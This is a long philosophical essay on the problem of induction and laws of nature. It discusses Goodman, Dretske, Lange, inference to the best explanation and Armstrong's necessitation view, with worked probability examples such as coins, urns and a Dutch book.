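For the fair coin the two sides are equal, since 1/1024 = 1/2 × 1/512. Suppose instead that we had been 99% sure the coin was fair and had given a 1% probability to its having two heads. After nine heads, the probability that it has two heads is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/512), or about 0.84. The probability of heads on the tenth toss has risen from 0.505 to about 0.92. The nine heads now affect this probability because we think a feature of the coin may be responsible for all of them.

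If "support" means raising a hypothesis's probability, Goodman was wrong to deny that instances support accidental generalisations. Sober imagines filling an urn with 1,000 balls drawn at random from a source that is half green and half red. If all the balls in the urn were green, it would be a fluke. Yet every green ball we draw makes it more probable that they all are, though each ball we have not seen still has an even chance of being green. (Sober puts each ball back and says that the chance of drawing green next also stays at one half. That isn't quite right, because we might draw a ball we have already seen.) Goodman's claim is more plausible if support must also make unobserved cases more likely to fit the generalisation.

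### Dretske's argument

Empiricists had often worried that if laws are more than universal truths, observations cannot support them. We would be like someone who surveys bachelors to find out whether it is *necessarily* true that all bachelors are unmarried. Dretske thinks that universal truths have the more serious problem. His argument goes roughly like this:

- Evidence confirms a generalisation, in the sense that matters for prediction, only if it makes unexamined cases more likely to resemble the examined ones.
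- It does this only through a hypothesis that explains the examined cases and also implies something about the unexamined ones.
- A universal truth does not explain its instances. "All ten tosses land heads" guarantees that the tenth will, but gives no reason why it does.
- A law does explain its instances. A universal truth can therefore get this kind of support only with the help of a law.

Two further examples illustrate the second step. Dretske and his wife, both over thirty, enter a hotel ballroom. Their presence slightly raises the probability that everyone there is over thirty, but only by content cutting. The hypothesis that the event is a class reunion, however, would explain why they are there and imply that the other guests are about the same age. Similarly, if someone draws 24 marbles at random from an urn and all are red, we have a reason to think the rest are red. We would have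 no such reason if a person of unknown motives had picked out 24 red marbles to show us, because that choice would explain the sample's colour whatever the colour of the rest.

Dretske concludes that a law must be more than a universal truth, and he takes it to be a relation between properties. This is consistent with van Fraassen's point that a law is never more probable than the generalisation it entails. In the example of the possibly two-headed coin, "all ten tosses land heads" ends up with a probability of about 0.92, and "the coin has two heads" with 0.84. But the generalisation gets most of its probability from the hypothesis that the coin has two heads.

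### Accidents that sampling supports

Dretske's examples also show that an accidental generalisation can receive the more useful kind of support. It is not a law that everyone in that ballroom is over thirty, or that all the marbles in that urn are red. In Lange's example, finding one ripe pear on a tree may be a good reason to expect the others to be ripe, although it is not a law that pears on this tree are ripe today. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if one passenger on a bus is moving northward, we can conclude that they all are, but if one passenger was born on a prime-numbered day of the month, we can't conclude anything about the others. Both generalisations would be accidental if true, so lawlikeness cannot explain this difference.

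Dretske can reply that background laws are involved. Pears on the same tree ripen under similar conditions, and passengers move with their bus. He says that laws help to confirm generalisations that are not laws. This thesis is weaker than Goodman's, since it does not require the generalisation itself to be lawlike.

Even the weaker thesis is open to doubt. Suppose we know that a friend has filled an urn with marbles of a single colour, but we do not know which. If we draw a red marble, we can infer that all the others are red. We may assume some laws here, such as that marbles do not change colour when unobserved, but the friend's decision, not a law, connects the marbles. Sober's condition requires only a correlation, and beliefs about a particular person's actions can supply one. Dretske's argument still shows that instances alone are not enough. We also need a belief that connects the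 observed cases with the unobserved ones, such as a belief in a law.

*Enumerative Induction and Lawlikeness* (Spohn 2005) suggests a closer link between learning from instances and laws. It uses a theory of degrees of disbelief to prove that schemes for learning from positive instances correspond uniquely to mixtures of hypotheses about possible laws. We can therefore describe someone who learns this way as if they were weighing up possible laws. But the theorem does not show that such a person must believe in laws, or that a law is more than a regularity.

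### Treating a hypothesis as a law

Lange accepts the counterexamples but thinks that Goodman and Dretske were close to an important truth. An instance of a generalisation can support predictions about a wide or narrow range of cases. If the hypothesis is that all emeralds are green and all rubies are red, a green emerald normally supports predictions about other emeralds but not about rubies. In the pear example, a ripe pear supports predictions about every pear on the tree. It also supports the claim that if there had been a pear on the third branch, it would have been ripe, but not the claim that a pear would have been ripe if an experimenter had kept it at a very different temperature. Newton, by contrast, took successful predictions to support his law of gravitation for any distance there might have been between the Earth and the moon.

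Lange calls support with this wide reach *inductive confirmation*. We confirm a set of hypotheses inductively if we let one successful prediction of a hypothesis in the set support all its other predictions about actual or merely possible circumstances that are logically consistent with the whole set. Treating a hypothesis as a law means being willing to confirm it in this way.

Lange thinks that this policy matters most when scientists know little about a subject. With the pears, we know from background knowledge where to stop. Henrietta Leavitt had no comparable theory when she studied Cepheids, stars whose brightness varies in a regular cycle. She found a relation between cycle length and luminosity in a few of them, and took it to hold for all the others. Astronomers later used this relation to work out the distance to the Andromeda nebula and show that it lies outside our galaxy. According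 to Lange, any narrower limit would have been arbitrary without a prior reason for it. The same goes for a psychiatrist who tests a drug on patients with a particular diagnosis. If the shared diagnosis is her reason for expecting other patients to respond similarly, that reason applies equally to patients who might have existed but never did.

Lange then argues that, trivial cases aside, the laws and what follows from them form the only set for which the policy never leads to false predictions. Suppose we add an accidental truth to the set, such as that the matches in a certain book never light. The enlarged set is logically consistent with someone striking one of those matches. But if someone had struck one in normal conditions, it would have lit, so the set gives a false prediction. Scientists therefore have a reason to care which truths are laws, because the laws are the hypotheses they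 can safely extend this far.

It is less clear that Lange gives scientists a reason to expect success. He says they are entitled to gamble on such a strategy without prior evidence, but that this entitlement is not a good reason to believe it will succeed. The strategy also depends on qualified observers agreeing about what would count as new cases going on in the same way as the old ones. We agree that green emeralds should be followed by more green emeralds. A community that had always sorted stones into grue and bleen might agree just as readily that they should be followed by blue ones, and Lange's view would seem to entitle that community to its gamble too.

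## Explanation as a reason to extend a pattern

We can learn about new cases from observed ones only if we believe that something connects them. Many philosophers think this connection has to be an explanation. They argue that if nothing explains why every sample of gold so far has melted at 1,064 °C, expecting the next sample to do the same is like expecting a run of luck to last. If something does explain it, we may be able to infer the explanation and use it to predict how other samples will behave. Believers in laws hope to use this kind of reasoning, called inference to the best explanation (IBE), to infer laws from observed regularities.

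### How the method works

Walker (2008), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Science*, illustrates IBE with British retail sales. In May 2008 they rose by more than in any month since comparable records began in 1986, although most other figures suggested that the economy was in serious trouble. A newspaper's economics editor considered four explanations. The economy might be healthier than people thought, the statisticians might have misread the data, warm weather might have brought shoppers out, or people might have wanted some fun before they had to cut back. The first conflicted with too much other evidence, the statisticians' good record counted against the second, and the rise was bigger than a warm spring usually produces. The last explanation fitted the other evidence and relied on a familiar fact about people, so it was the best of the four.

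Someone using IBE lists candidate explanations, compares them and accepts the best. Gilbert Harman, who named the method in 1965, suggested preferring hypotheses that are simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and that explain more. He did not say how to measure these virtues or what to do when they conflict. Peter Lipton later distinguished the "loveliness" of an explanation, which is how much understanding it would give us if it were true, from its "likeliness", which is how probable it is. A conspiracy theory, for example, can make sense of many facts and still be very improbable. If "best" only meant "likeliest", IBE would be the empty advice to believe whatever is most probable. Its defenders therefore have to claim that loveliness is a guide to likeliness.

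Scientists often seem to reason in this way. When Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and astronomers soon found Neptune. Darwin defended natural selection by writing that "it can hardly be supposed that a false theory would explain" so many kinds of fact so well. Lange (2023) reports in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation* that Darwin knew critics called this an unsafe way to argue. Darwin answered that people use it in everyday life and that great scientists had used it too.

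### Is enumerative induction a case of IBE?

Harman argued that enumerative induction is not a separate kind of good inference. If all the As we have observed are Bs, we may infer that all As are Bs only if that best explains what we observed. We must be able to reject rival explanations, such as that somebody biased the sample. This would account for the difference between Dretske's randomly drawn marbles and the ones somebody picked out to show us.

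He also thought that IBE reveals beliefs that enumerative induction leaves out. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* describes his example of someone who learns a fact from a scientific journal. She knows it only if she also knows that the sentence is not a misprint. Her belief that it is not a misprint plays no part in her reasoning if she simply generalises from the journal's past accuracy, but it does if she asks why the journal printed that sentence, since the best explanation rules out a misprint.

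Critics objected that "all ravens are black" does very little to explain why the ravens we have seen were black. Their genes would explain it much better, but people were confident that ravens are black long before they knew about genes. Weintraub (2012), in *Induction and inference to the best explanation*, accepts this objection and proposes that the generalisation explains instead why *we have come across* only black ravens. If all ravens are black, there were no others to come across. The hypothesis that only black ravens live in the places we visit would explain this equally well, but we reject it because it is less probable, so explanation is one consideration among several.

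Weintraub says the same about an urn. If every ball we draw is red, the hypothesis that all the balls are red explains our sample. But such an explanation does not always help us to predict. In Sober's randomly filled urn, the hypothesis that all the balls are green would explain a run of green draws, but nothing would explain why all the balls were green, so we can infer nothing from the run about the unseen balls.

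Weintraub also argues that we need more than enumerative induction. Hume thought we expect heat from a flame because we have always felt heat when we have seen one. H. H. Price pointed out in 1940 that we have not always felt it, since we see many flames from too far away. A rule that generalises only from unbroken regularities would therefore not let us conclude that flames are hot. Restricting the conclusion to flames we have been close to would leave out our belief that distant flames are hot as well. Saying that we merely fail to observe the heat of distant flames helps only if we can also explain how this differs from observing that there is none.

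Weintraub thinks that explanation gives us a reason to extend a pattern to cases where we don't observe it. If flames are always hot and heat weakens with distance, we can understand why someone across the room feels nothing, why a person standing nearer feels warm, and why thermometers in different places give different readings. The hypothesis that a flame is cold whenever *I* am far from it explains neither the nearer person's warmth nor the thermometer readings. By contrast, suppose someone sometimes gets a migraine after eating cheese. To save the generalisation that cheese always gives her a migraine, she would have to suppose that she sometimes has one without feeling it, which hardly makes sense. She should treat the occasions when she feels no migraine as real exceptions.

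A defender of enumerative induction could reply that we learned by induction how heat weakens with distance. But the experiences we learned it from probably had gaps too, so the defender would have to show that we never used an explanation to fill them. Weintraub has a good case that explanation guides our actual reasoning, though, as she says, this does not show that the reasoning is justified.

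### Patterns that nothing explains

Van Fraassen traces the appeal to laws back to the thought that someone who says there is no reason for the observed regularities can have no reason to expect them to continue. Bhogal, in *Induction and the Glue of the World*, generalizes this to any pattern. If we think nothing explains an observed pattern, we should not believe it will continue in unobserved cases. We do not need to know what the explanation is, as long as we think there is one.

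In Bhogal's first example, everyone in a medical sample who has a certain gene also has anaemia. Given what we already know about the gene and the illness, we think this is a coincidence, so we should not expect people with the gene outside the sample to be anaemic. We would have reason to expect this if we thought that the gene caused anaemia, that something else caused both, or that anaemia was very common in that population.

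Even a coincidence has an explanation in a sense. We could put together the histories of how each patient inherited the gene from a parent and why each became anaemic. Bhogal excludes explanations of this kind because they leave it a coincidence that the gene and the illness went together. He admits that it is hard to say exactly which explanations to exclude.

Galen Strawson imagines a computer screen of 800 by 400 pixels, on which a random device chooses the colour of every pixel ten times a second. By pure chance, the screen seems to show a film of a woman walking into a house and putting a kettle on. If we know how the screen works, we should not expect to see the kettle boil, because the film so far does not make a sensible next frame any more likely. Even if each pixel had only two possible colours, there would be 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ equally probable next frames, and nearly all of them would be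 meaningless dots.

In *Explanation as a Guide to Induction* (2005), Roger White proposes that explanatory considerations separate good inductions from bad ones, and he discusses a run of heads. If we are quite certain that a coin is evenly weighted and tossed normally, a run of heads is a fluke and gives us no reason to expect more. A run did give us reason to expect more heads from the coin that might have had two heads, because it pointed to an explanation.

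Statisticians face the same issue with spurious correlations. From 2000 to 2009, the amount of cheese that Americans ate per person rose and fell with the number of people who died tangled in their bedsheets, and the divorce rate in Maine followed the consumption of margarine. Cheese consumption is not a sound basis for forecasting these deaths. Such matches are easy to find in a large set of data. A thousand unrelated series make 499,500 pairs, so if one pair in 10,000 matches closely by chance, about 50 pairs will match.

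These cases support the thesis, but we can also account for them without the idea of explanation. With the screen and the fair coin, we already believe that earlier results make no difference to later ones, which is enough to rule out a prediction. Van Fraassen describes someone about to show us ten coins, all from Peter's pocket or all from Paul's. Peter had ten dimes and fifty nickels, and Paul had sixty dimes. If we think the two pockets equally likely and the first seven coins are dimes, we can be almost certain that the rest will be too, because the chance of drawing seven dimes in a row from Peter's coins is only about one in three million. Van Fraassen thinks this prediction rests entirely on our beliefs about the pockets, whether or not we call them explanatory.

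A defender of the thesis can answer that the explanation of the seven dimes is that the coins came from Paul's pocket. That seems right, but then the explanation need not be a law, as in the example of the friend who filled an urn with marbles of one colour.

### Oracles, demons and a film that stops

Bhogal himself gives a counterexample to the thesis. In it, all the Fs we have observed have been Gs, and an oracle we have good reason to trust tells us that this was a fluke but that, by coincidence, all future Fs will be Gs too. We should believe the oracle, so we should expect the pattern to continue even though we think nothing explains it. Alternatively, we might learn of a demon who enjoys making flukes continue.

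Bhogal therefore adds an exception. If we think that nothing explains an observed pattern, we should not believe that it will continue *unless we have special information that it will*. He explains special information only by comparing it with what we know about the oracle and the demon. If it included every reason for expecting the pattern to continue, the amended thesis would be trivial, since it would only mean that we should not expect this without a reason. On a narrower and more interesting reading, an observed pattern *by itself* gives us no reason to expect more of the same if we think that nothing explains it. The oracle case fits this reading because the oracle's word would justify our prediction even if we had never seen an F, so the earlier Fs contribute nothing to the justification.

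The thesis is also too weak, because an explanation of the observed cases may not apply to any others. Suppose that everyone in the medical sample who had the gene was anaemic because the researchers recruited their patients at an anaemia clinic. This explains the pattern but gives us no reason to expect it elsewhere. Bhogal makes the same point with another screen, which plays an ordinary film for five minutes after someone turns it on and then colours its pixels at random. If we know this and have watched the first two minutes, we should expect three more minutes of film and then random colours.

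Bhogal's stronger thesis concerns the extended pattern, which includes both observed and unobserved cases. If we think that nothing would explain the extended pattern even if it held, we should not expect the observed pattern to extend that far, again unless we have special information. Bhogal asks us to judge this by our present beliefs about what explains what, not by the beliefs we would form if we learned that the extended pattern held. If we learned that the gene and anaemia went together everywhere, for example, we would probably decide that we had been wrong to call the pattern a coincidence.

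On the stronger thesis, someone who expects all gold to melt at 1,064 °C must think that something would explain why all of it does. A law about all gold might explain this, but a law that covered only the gold melted before today would not. Bhogal, himself a Humean, thinks the thesis is a serious problem for Humeans, because they have nothing outside the mosaic to explain its most general patterns. The thesis also relies on some answer to Goodman. "Every F is G until May 2030, and H after that" fits the same observations as "every F is G", and Bhogal simply says that the first does not continue the pattern in the ordinary sense.

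### The best of a bad lot

If we should extend only the patterns that something explains, we need a reliable way of finding explanations. Van Fraassen objects that we can use IBE only to choose among hypotheses that somebody has thought of, and these may all be false. We may then pick "the best of a bad lot". In 1859, after the success with Neptune, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Physicists now explain the oddity with Einstein's general theory of relativity, which nobody could have considered at the time.

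One reply is that van Fraassen has not shown that the true explanation is usually missing from the list. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) answer in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that he does not have to, because it is people who rely on IBE who need a reason to think the truth is on their list. They argue that anyone who relies on IBE without such a reason is assuming that humans have a special gift for hitting on the right hypotheses.

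Lipton suggested that we can always complete the list of hypotheses by adding "none of the above", so that one of them must be true. But Dellsén points out in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* that we cannot usefully compare this addition with the others, because any hypothesis that explained anything would beat its own negation. If you come home to a broken lock and missing valuables, for example, "there was a burglary" explains what you see, while "there was no burglary" explains nothing.

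Lipton also argued that the objection undermines itself. Van Fraassen allows that scientists are good at ranking the theories they have. Lipton says that to do this they need background theories that are roughly true, and that they found those theories by IBE, so they must often have had true theories on their lists. Dellsén replies that being good at ranking could mean two things. If it means ranking theories according to the evidence, scientists can do it with false background theories, because evidence can mislead. If it means ranking theories by how close they are to the truth, scientists often fail. For example, many geologists had good evidence against Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift when he proposed it, though it was nearer the truth than the view that continents stay where they are.

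Jonah Schupbach defends IBE differently. He argues that even a valid deductive argument can lead to a false conclusion if it starts from false premises, so it seems unfair to blame IBE for a bad list of explanations. Dellsén answers with a case where the premises are true. Someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and finds that some cheese has gone. The explanations she considers are an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is indeed the best of these, but it is still very improbable, so she should not believe in it just because she hasn't thought of mice.

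These exchanges suggest that IBE needs a more careful formulation. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, thinks that bad lots refute only poorly formulated versions. Alan Musgrave and Lipton require the best explanation also to be good enough, which would exclude the prank, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) notes that nobody has a criterion for what is good enough. Theo Kuipers concludes only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the others on the list. That avoids the objection, but it is not enough to justify believing that a law holds, since Newton's law of gravitation could be closer to the truth than every rival on a physicist's list and still be false.

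### Can explanatory merit add probability?

Van Fraassen's other main objection concerns degrees of belief. Suppose that when evidence comes in, a believer in IBE gives a bonus to the hypothesis that best explains it, so that its probability ends up higher than it would be under Bayes' theorem. Someone who knows her rule can offer her a Dutch book, a series of bets that each look fair to her at the time but together are certain to lose her money.

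For example, suppose she knows that a coin is either fair or two-headed, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. She is about to see one toss. For her, the probability of heads is three quarters. If the coin does land heads, Bayes' theorem gives the two-headed hypothesis a probability of two thirds. But two heads would explain the result better than luck would, so she plans to raise this to four fifths. A bookmaker offers her these deals:

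- Before the toss, she sells him a ticket for £20 that pays £30 if the coin has two heads. If the toss lands tails, they cancel the sale.
- Also before the toss, she accepts a bet that wins her £1 on heads and costs her £3 on tails.
- If the toss lands heads, she buys the ticket back for £24, which is four fifths of £30.

| Toss | Ticket | Bet on the toss | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heads | −£4 | +£1 | −£3 |
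| Tails | £0 | −£3 | −£3 |

She loses £3 whichever way the coin lands. Without the bonus, she would have paid only £20 to buy the ticket back, and would have finished £1 ahead if the coin landed heads. Van Fraassen concludes that a probabilistic version of IBE either agrees with Bayes' theorem and adds nothing, or is incoherent.

Some philosophers accept that the bonus exposes people to bets like these but deny that this makes it irrational. Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms point out that a loss in one respect may be worth a gain in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Igor Douven and others have results in which rules with an explanatory bonus favour the true hypothesis sooner, on average, than Bayes' rule does. Most of us never meet a bookmaker who knows how we revise our beliefs, so the speed could be worth the risk. But that depends on what the world is like, and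 an inductive sceptic will ask how we know what it is like.

Jonathan Weisberg avoids the bonus by proposing that explanatory considerations help determine which probabilities it is rational to start with. Someone who follows his proposal always updates by Bayes' theorem, so the bookmaker cannot exploit her. But it is hard to say how much extra probability a good explanation should get at the start, and Weisberg admits that his proposal does little to settle this.

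The choice between these replies matters for laws. Suppose we give a prior probability of 0.19 to "all gold melts at 1,064 °C, and this is a law" and 0.01 to "all gold melts at 1,064 °C, but by accident", because we think a law would explain the regularity. As before, suppose that each sample has a one-half chance of melting at that temperature if neither is true. After ten samples, the law has a probability of about 0.946 and the accident about 0.050. The law is still 19 times as probable as the accident, as it was before we melted any gold. On Weisberg's view, explanation can give the law an advantage over the accident only through the priors. With a bonus, the samples could increase that advantage, but we would risk a Dutch book.

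Van Fraassen also argues that better explanations tend to be less probable, since they are more informative and more informative theories have more ways of being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is obvious only when one theory extends the other. "It is a law that A" does extend "A", but its real rival is the claim that A is true by accident, and explanation could still make the law more probable than that.

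### Hume's dilemma again

Inference to the best explanation (IBE) is ampliative, and Weintraub thinks that Hume's argument applies to it with only small changes. The assumption that nature is explicable replaces the assumption that nature is uniform. We cannot prove this new assumption by reasoning alone. If we argue that it best explains what we have observed, we use IBE to support IBE, and if we argue that explanations have usually turned out well so far, we use induction, which she considers a form of IBE. She concludes that IBE is at least as open to scepticism as enumerative induction.

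People who think enumerative induction is independent of IBE are slightly better placed to defend IBE, because they can treat successes such as the discovery of Neptune as instances that support its reliability, just as black ravens support "all ravens are black". This argument might persuade someone who trusts induction but doubts IBE. It has no force against a sceptic who doubts both.

Richard Boyd argued instead that scientists' methods work so well because the theories behind them are roughly true, and that inference to the best explanation (IBE) must be reliable because it produced most of those theories. This argument itself uses IBE. Stathis Psillos thinks the circularity is harmless, because using IBE does not guarantee the conclusion that IBE is reliable. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a community that always inferred the *worst* explanation could defend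 its rule in the same way, much as the counter-inductivist could. Its rule would constantly fail, and because the rule's reliability would be a terrible explanation of those failures, the community would infer that the rule is reliable. Psillos can reply that the failures give the community a reason to distrust its rule, but our own explanations have sometimes been wrong too, and he does not say how many errors would be too many.

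Psychological evidence on how well people use explanations is mixed. Tania Lombrozo found that people can greatly overrate the probability of simple explanations. But in experiments by Douven and Schupbach, participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to make more accurate judgements. Woodward (2024), in *Inference to the Only Explanation*, doubts that explanatory merit is generally a guide to the truth. He thinks finding explanations is a separate goal of science, and not usually a way of telling which hypotheses are true.

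Even if IBE cannot answer Hume, it improves on simply expecting more of the same. When we use it, we have to ask how researchers chose their sample, whether a missing observation is a real exception, and how far the cause of a pattern extends. IBE may also give us a reason to believe in laws, which the uniformity principle could not do. There are no mile-wide uranium spheres because uranium has a critical mass, whereas the absence of gold ones depends on where gold happens to have collected. This difference supports a belief in laws only if we accept that a law explains the regularity, and that a law for all places and times explains our observations better than one that holds only where we have looked.

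## Inferring necessary connections from observed regularities

David Armstrong thought that a law that holds at all places and times explains our observations, and that this solves the problem of induction. In *What is a Law of Nature?* (1983), he argued that inductive scepticism is unavoidable if laws are only regularities, but not if they are relations of necessitation. John Foster and Brian Ellis have used different accounts of laws to argue for the same conclusion. Critics reply that our observations support, at most, a necessary connection that has held up to now.

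### Armstrong's two steps

Armstrong took properties to be universals, entities that are wholly present in everything that has them. The F-ness of one thing is literally the F-ness of another. He wrote a law as N(F, G), which means that F-ness necessitates G-ness. As Beebee (2011), in *Necessary connections and the problem of induction*, explains, he splits an induction into two steps:

- All observed Fs have been Gs. The best explanation of this is that F-ness necessitates G-ness, so we infer that it does.
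- If F-ness necessitates G-ness, then all Fs are Gs. So the Fs nobody has observed are Gs too.

The first step is an inference to the best explanation (IBE) and the second is a deduction. Armstrong thought that an inference straight from observed Fs to all Fs could not be justified.

Armstrong also thought that a mere regularity can't replace the law in this argument. "All Fs are Gs" amounts to "all observed Fs are Gs, and all unobserved Fs are Gs". The first half is what we wanted to explain, and nothing explains itself. The second half doesn't explain it either, just as gold that nobody has melted does not explain how the melted samples behaved. Weintraub might disagree, since she thinks a generalisation can explain why we have seen only black ravens, but Armstrong wanted to explain why those ravens were black.

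Necessitation is meant to explain why the observed Fs were Gs by showing that they had to be. This is often a poor explanation. Beebee points out that "emus don't fly because they can't" is true but tells us very little, and that a good answer would mention their weight and the size of their wings. Similarly, we would explain gold's melting point by the way its atoms bind. Humeans can accept explanations like these, which trace one regularity to a more general one or describe a mechanism. Necessitation is the sole candidate explanation only when a regularity is fundamental, meaning that it does not follow from anything more general. Armstrong's argument therefore applies most directly to basic physics.

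### Gravity and electrons

Foster's example comes from basic physics. *Induction and Natural Necessities* (Psillos, 2017) reports that Foster argued that the best explanation of how bodies have gravitated so far is that they do so by natural necessity, and concluded that they always will. He distinguished this from "extrapolative induction", which merely extends the pattern. Foster later rejected Armstrong's account of what laws are and held that they express the intentions of God.

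Ellis (1998), in *An Essentialist Perspective on the Problem of Induction*, rejects the idea that laws are imposed on things from outside, which he thinks turns things into puppets. On his view, things behave as they do because of what they are. Part of being an electron is being disposed to repel other electrons, so electrons repel each other in every possible world that contains them. Armstrong, by contrast, thought that the same universals could exist without the necessitation between them.

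Ellis says that if we had good reason to believe that the As we have observed belong to a natural kind, and that being B is essential to that kind, the inference to "all As are Bs" would be "justified automatically". We would then need to explain any apparent exception, perhaps by saying that it was not really an A, that we failed to trigger its disposition, that something masked the effect, or that we were wrong about the essence. He does not extend this to everything we generalise about. Members of a biological species differ from one another, so species are only roughly like natural kinds, and social institutions are not natural kinds at all.

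Ellis also thinks that essences solve Goodman's riddle. The date when something exists is an accidental fact about it, so its essential nature can't depend on the date, and nothing can be grue by nature. This gives a reason why "green" and "grue" differ, which neither entrenchment nor our sense of similarity did. But it assumes that essentialism is true and that science has found roughly the right kinds. Ellis defends the second assumption by saying that if another way of classifying things were compatible with the achievements of science, we would all have heard about it. Goodman could reply that classifying things with predicates like "grue" is such a way.

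### A connection that has held so far

Beebee grants Armstrong a great deal. For the sake of argument, she accepts that IBE is rational, and that a necessary connection is the best explanation of any fundamental regularity that holds throughout space and time. But until we have solved the problem of induction, we have no reason to think that any regularity does hold throughout space and time. We only have the observed Fs to explain, and there are two hypotheses that would explain them:

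- The timeless hypothesis: F and G are necessarily connected at all times.
- The so-far hypothesis: F and G have been necessarily connected so far.

If either is true, the Fs we have observed had to be Gs. But the so-far hypothesis entails nothing about the next F.

The best explanation of two facts together may not be the best explanation of one of them. If a kitchen floor is wet on Monday, is dried, and is wet again on Tuesday, a leaking pipe may be the best explanation. But if we only know about Monday, a spilled glass of water may explain the wet floor just as well. Similarly, a timeless connection could be the best explanation of a regularity that holds forever without being the best explanation of the part we have observed. Armstrong would then need a further inference from "connected so far" to "connected at all times", which is the kind of inductive inference he was trying to justify.

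The timeless hypothesis entails the other, so the two are not rivals in the ordinary sense. Its real rivals are hypotheses on which the connection lapses at some point. Suppose we are sure that F and G are necessarily connected now, and that we would notice at once if the connection lapsed. We give a probability of 0.5 to its never lapsing, and 0.05 to its lapsing on each of ten future dates. If the first five dates pass without a lapse, the probability of a timeless connection rises to 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. But the probability of a lapse on the sixth date also rises, from 0.05 to about 0.067, so the timeless hypothesis remains ten times as probable as a lapse on that date.

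Observation can refute hypotheses that the connection has already ended, but it does not favour the hypothesis that the connection is timeless over hypotheses that it will end later. Anyone who prefers the timeless hypothesis needs another reason.

### Could a necessary connection lapse?

Armstrong thought that necessary connections can't lapse. He argued that because F-ness and G-ness are exactly the same in all their instances, they can't be related in one way at one time and in a different way at another. If he is right, a connection that has held so far must be timeless, and the so-far hypothesis is all he needs.

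Beebee responds that Armstrong takes necessitation to be contingent. In his view, the same F-ness and G-ness exist unconnected in other possible worlds, so it is hard to see why they could not become disconnected in this one. She imagines God gluing F-ness to G-ness for the first few billion years, then removing the glue in 2010. Psillos agrees that neither universal would have to change, since the connection is not part of what either is. His example is smallpox, which he says used to necessitate death but no longer does. The example is poor, because many people survived smallpox long before there was a vaccine, but his point doesn't depend on it.

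A supporter of Armstrong might insist that a relation that can lapse is not real necessity. Beebee is willing to give up the word "necessity" and say instead that God could have joined F-ness and G-ness by a different relation, one that guarantees that any F before 2010 is a G but not that later Fs are. She also argues that Armstrong's own theory allows temporary laws. He accepts that there might be "cosmic epochs" with different laws, and he recognises "oaken" laws, on which Fs are Gs unless some further factor interferes. For all a sceptic knows, the arrival of a certain date might be such a factor.

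Hildebrand takes Armstrong's side. In his survey of non-Humean theories, he says that using them to justify induction requires the premise that natural necessities won't change, and he has defended that premise. He defines necessitation as the relation such that, necessarily, if it holds between F and G, then all Fs are Gs. "All Fs" includes future ones, so a relation that lapsed could never have been necessitation.

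Hildebrand also thinks that theories based on universals may explain regularity better than theories on which laws are basic facts with no further structure. A basic law could have any content, even a random-looking arrangement of events, so we would still have to ask why the laws produce regularities. He compares this to explaining a poker dealer's royal flush by saying that a demon wanted the dealer to have it, which leaves us wondering why the demon wanted that. Laws that connect universals, by contrast, seem bound to produce regularities in the long run, however complicated they are.

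On this theory, necessary connections entail uniformity for all time. But a definition of necessitation can't show that necessitation connects F and G in our world. God's temporary relation would have produced the same observations. We still need a reason to think that a theory with a permanent relation is better than one with a temporary relation.

Essentialism seems to do better, because if producing Gs is part of what it is to be an F, Fs cannot stop producing Gs. Beebee replies that whether this helps depends on how we identify Fs. If we go by appearances, the next white, salty crystals from the salt cellar may belong to a different kind and may not dissolve in water. Jadeite and nephrite, for example, are different kinds that look alike, so people call both jade. If we instead count only things with the essence of salt as salt, then all salt is disposed to dissolve, but we do not know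 that the next crystals will be salt. Hume made much the same point about bread's power to nourish.

The same could happen with the basic particles of physics. Beebee imagines "schmelectrons", particles that behave quite differently from electrons. Essentialism does not guarantee that electrons will still exist tomorrow. Schmelectrons could replace them without any electron changing its nature, because the electrons could simply go out of existence. She compares this with killing a man called Bert. Bert has not turned into something that was never a person, but there is now a corpse where he used to be.

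Psillos thinks that essences might allow for change. A magnet stops being magnetic when heated past its Curie point, a temperature that depends on the material. He suggests that an essence could work in a similar way, producing one sort of behaviour under some conditions and another under others, though he does not claim that magnetism is essential to anything. The ban on natures that depend on dates would not exclude this, because the change depends on temperature. If the universe is cooling towards a temperature at which electrons behave differently, that behaviour could be part of their nature, and no observation so far would have revealed it.

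### Is a timeless connection simpler?

Even if necessary connections can lapse, a timeless one may still better explain an observed regularity because it is simpler. A connection that lapses must do so at a particular time, and any time we choose looks arbitrary.

Beebee answers that the so-far hypothesis does not mention a time either, since it leaves the future open. One could object that this only hides the problem, because if the hypothesis is true and the connection is not timeless, the connection must lapse at some time. She replies that good explanations often leave such details open. For example, an injury to Liverpool's striker, Torres, can explain why they have not been scoring even if nobody knows when he will be back.

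That seems right about explaining past results, but anyone who wants to predict next month's results needs to know when Torres will be back. A defender of Armstrong can therefore accept the so-far hypothesis and ask which way of making it true is most probable. If simplicity is a guide to truth, a timeless connection has an advantage over a connection that lapses on any one date. But confident predictions are justified only if the timeless connection is much more probable than all the connections that will lapse fairly soon combined. In the example with ten dates, we just assumed that it was initially as probable as all the lapsing connections combined.

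Eduardo Castro defends Armstrong by appealing to unification. As Psillos reports, Castro argues that one timeless connection unifies all the time-limited ones, such as those that hold until today or until tomorrow. Someone who believes in a timeless connection between being a raven and being black can deduce that the next raven will be black. But someone who believes in a time-limited connection has to infer that connection first and then take a further, inductive step to a timeless one.

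Psillos objects that we need not believe in a separate connection for each time limit. We can believe in one connection that might break, without saying when. We can then keep predicting that ravens will be black as long as we have no reason to think the connection has broken, and we never have to infer that it is timeless.

But to expect an unbroken connection to stay unbroken is already to expect the future to resemble the past, so a breakable connection does nothing to justify predictions. It may also explain the past less well than a timeless one, since we might wonder why a connection that could have broken at any time has lasted for billions of years. Psillos considers adding "and it has not broken" to his explanation, and says this is no more complicated than Armstrong's, which includes the claim that the connection is *unbreakable*. But adding that the connection has not broken doesn't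 explain why it hasn't, as its being unbreakable would.

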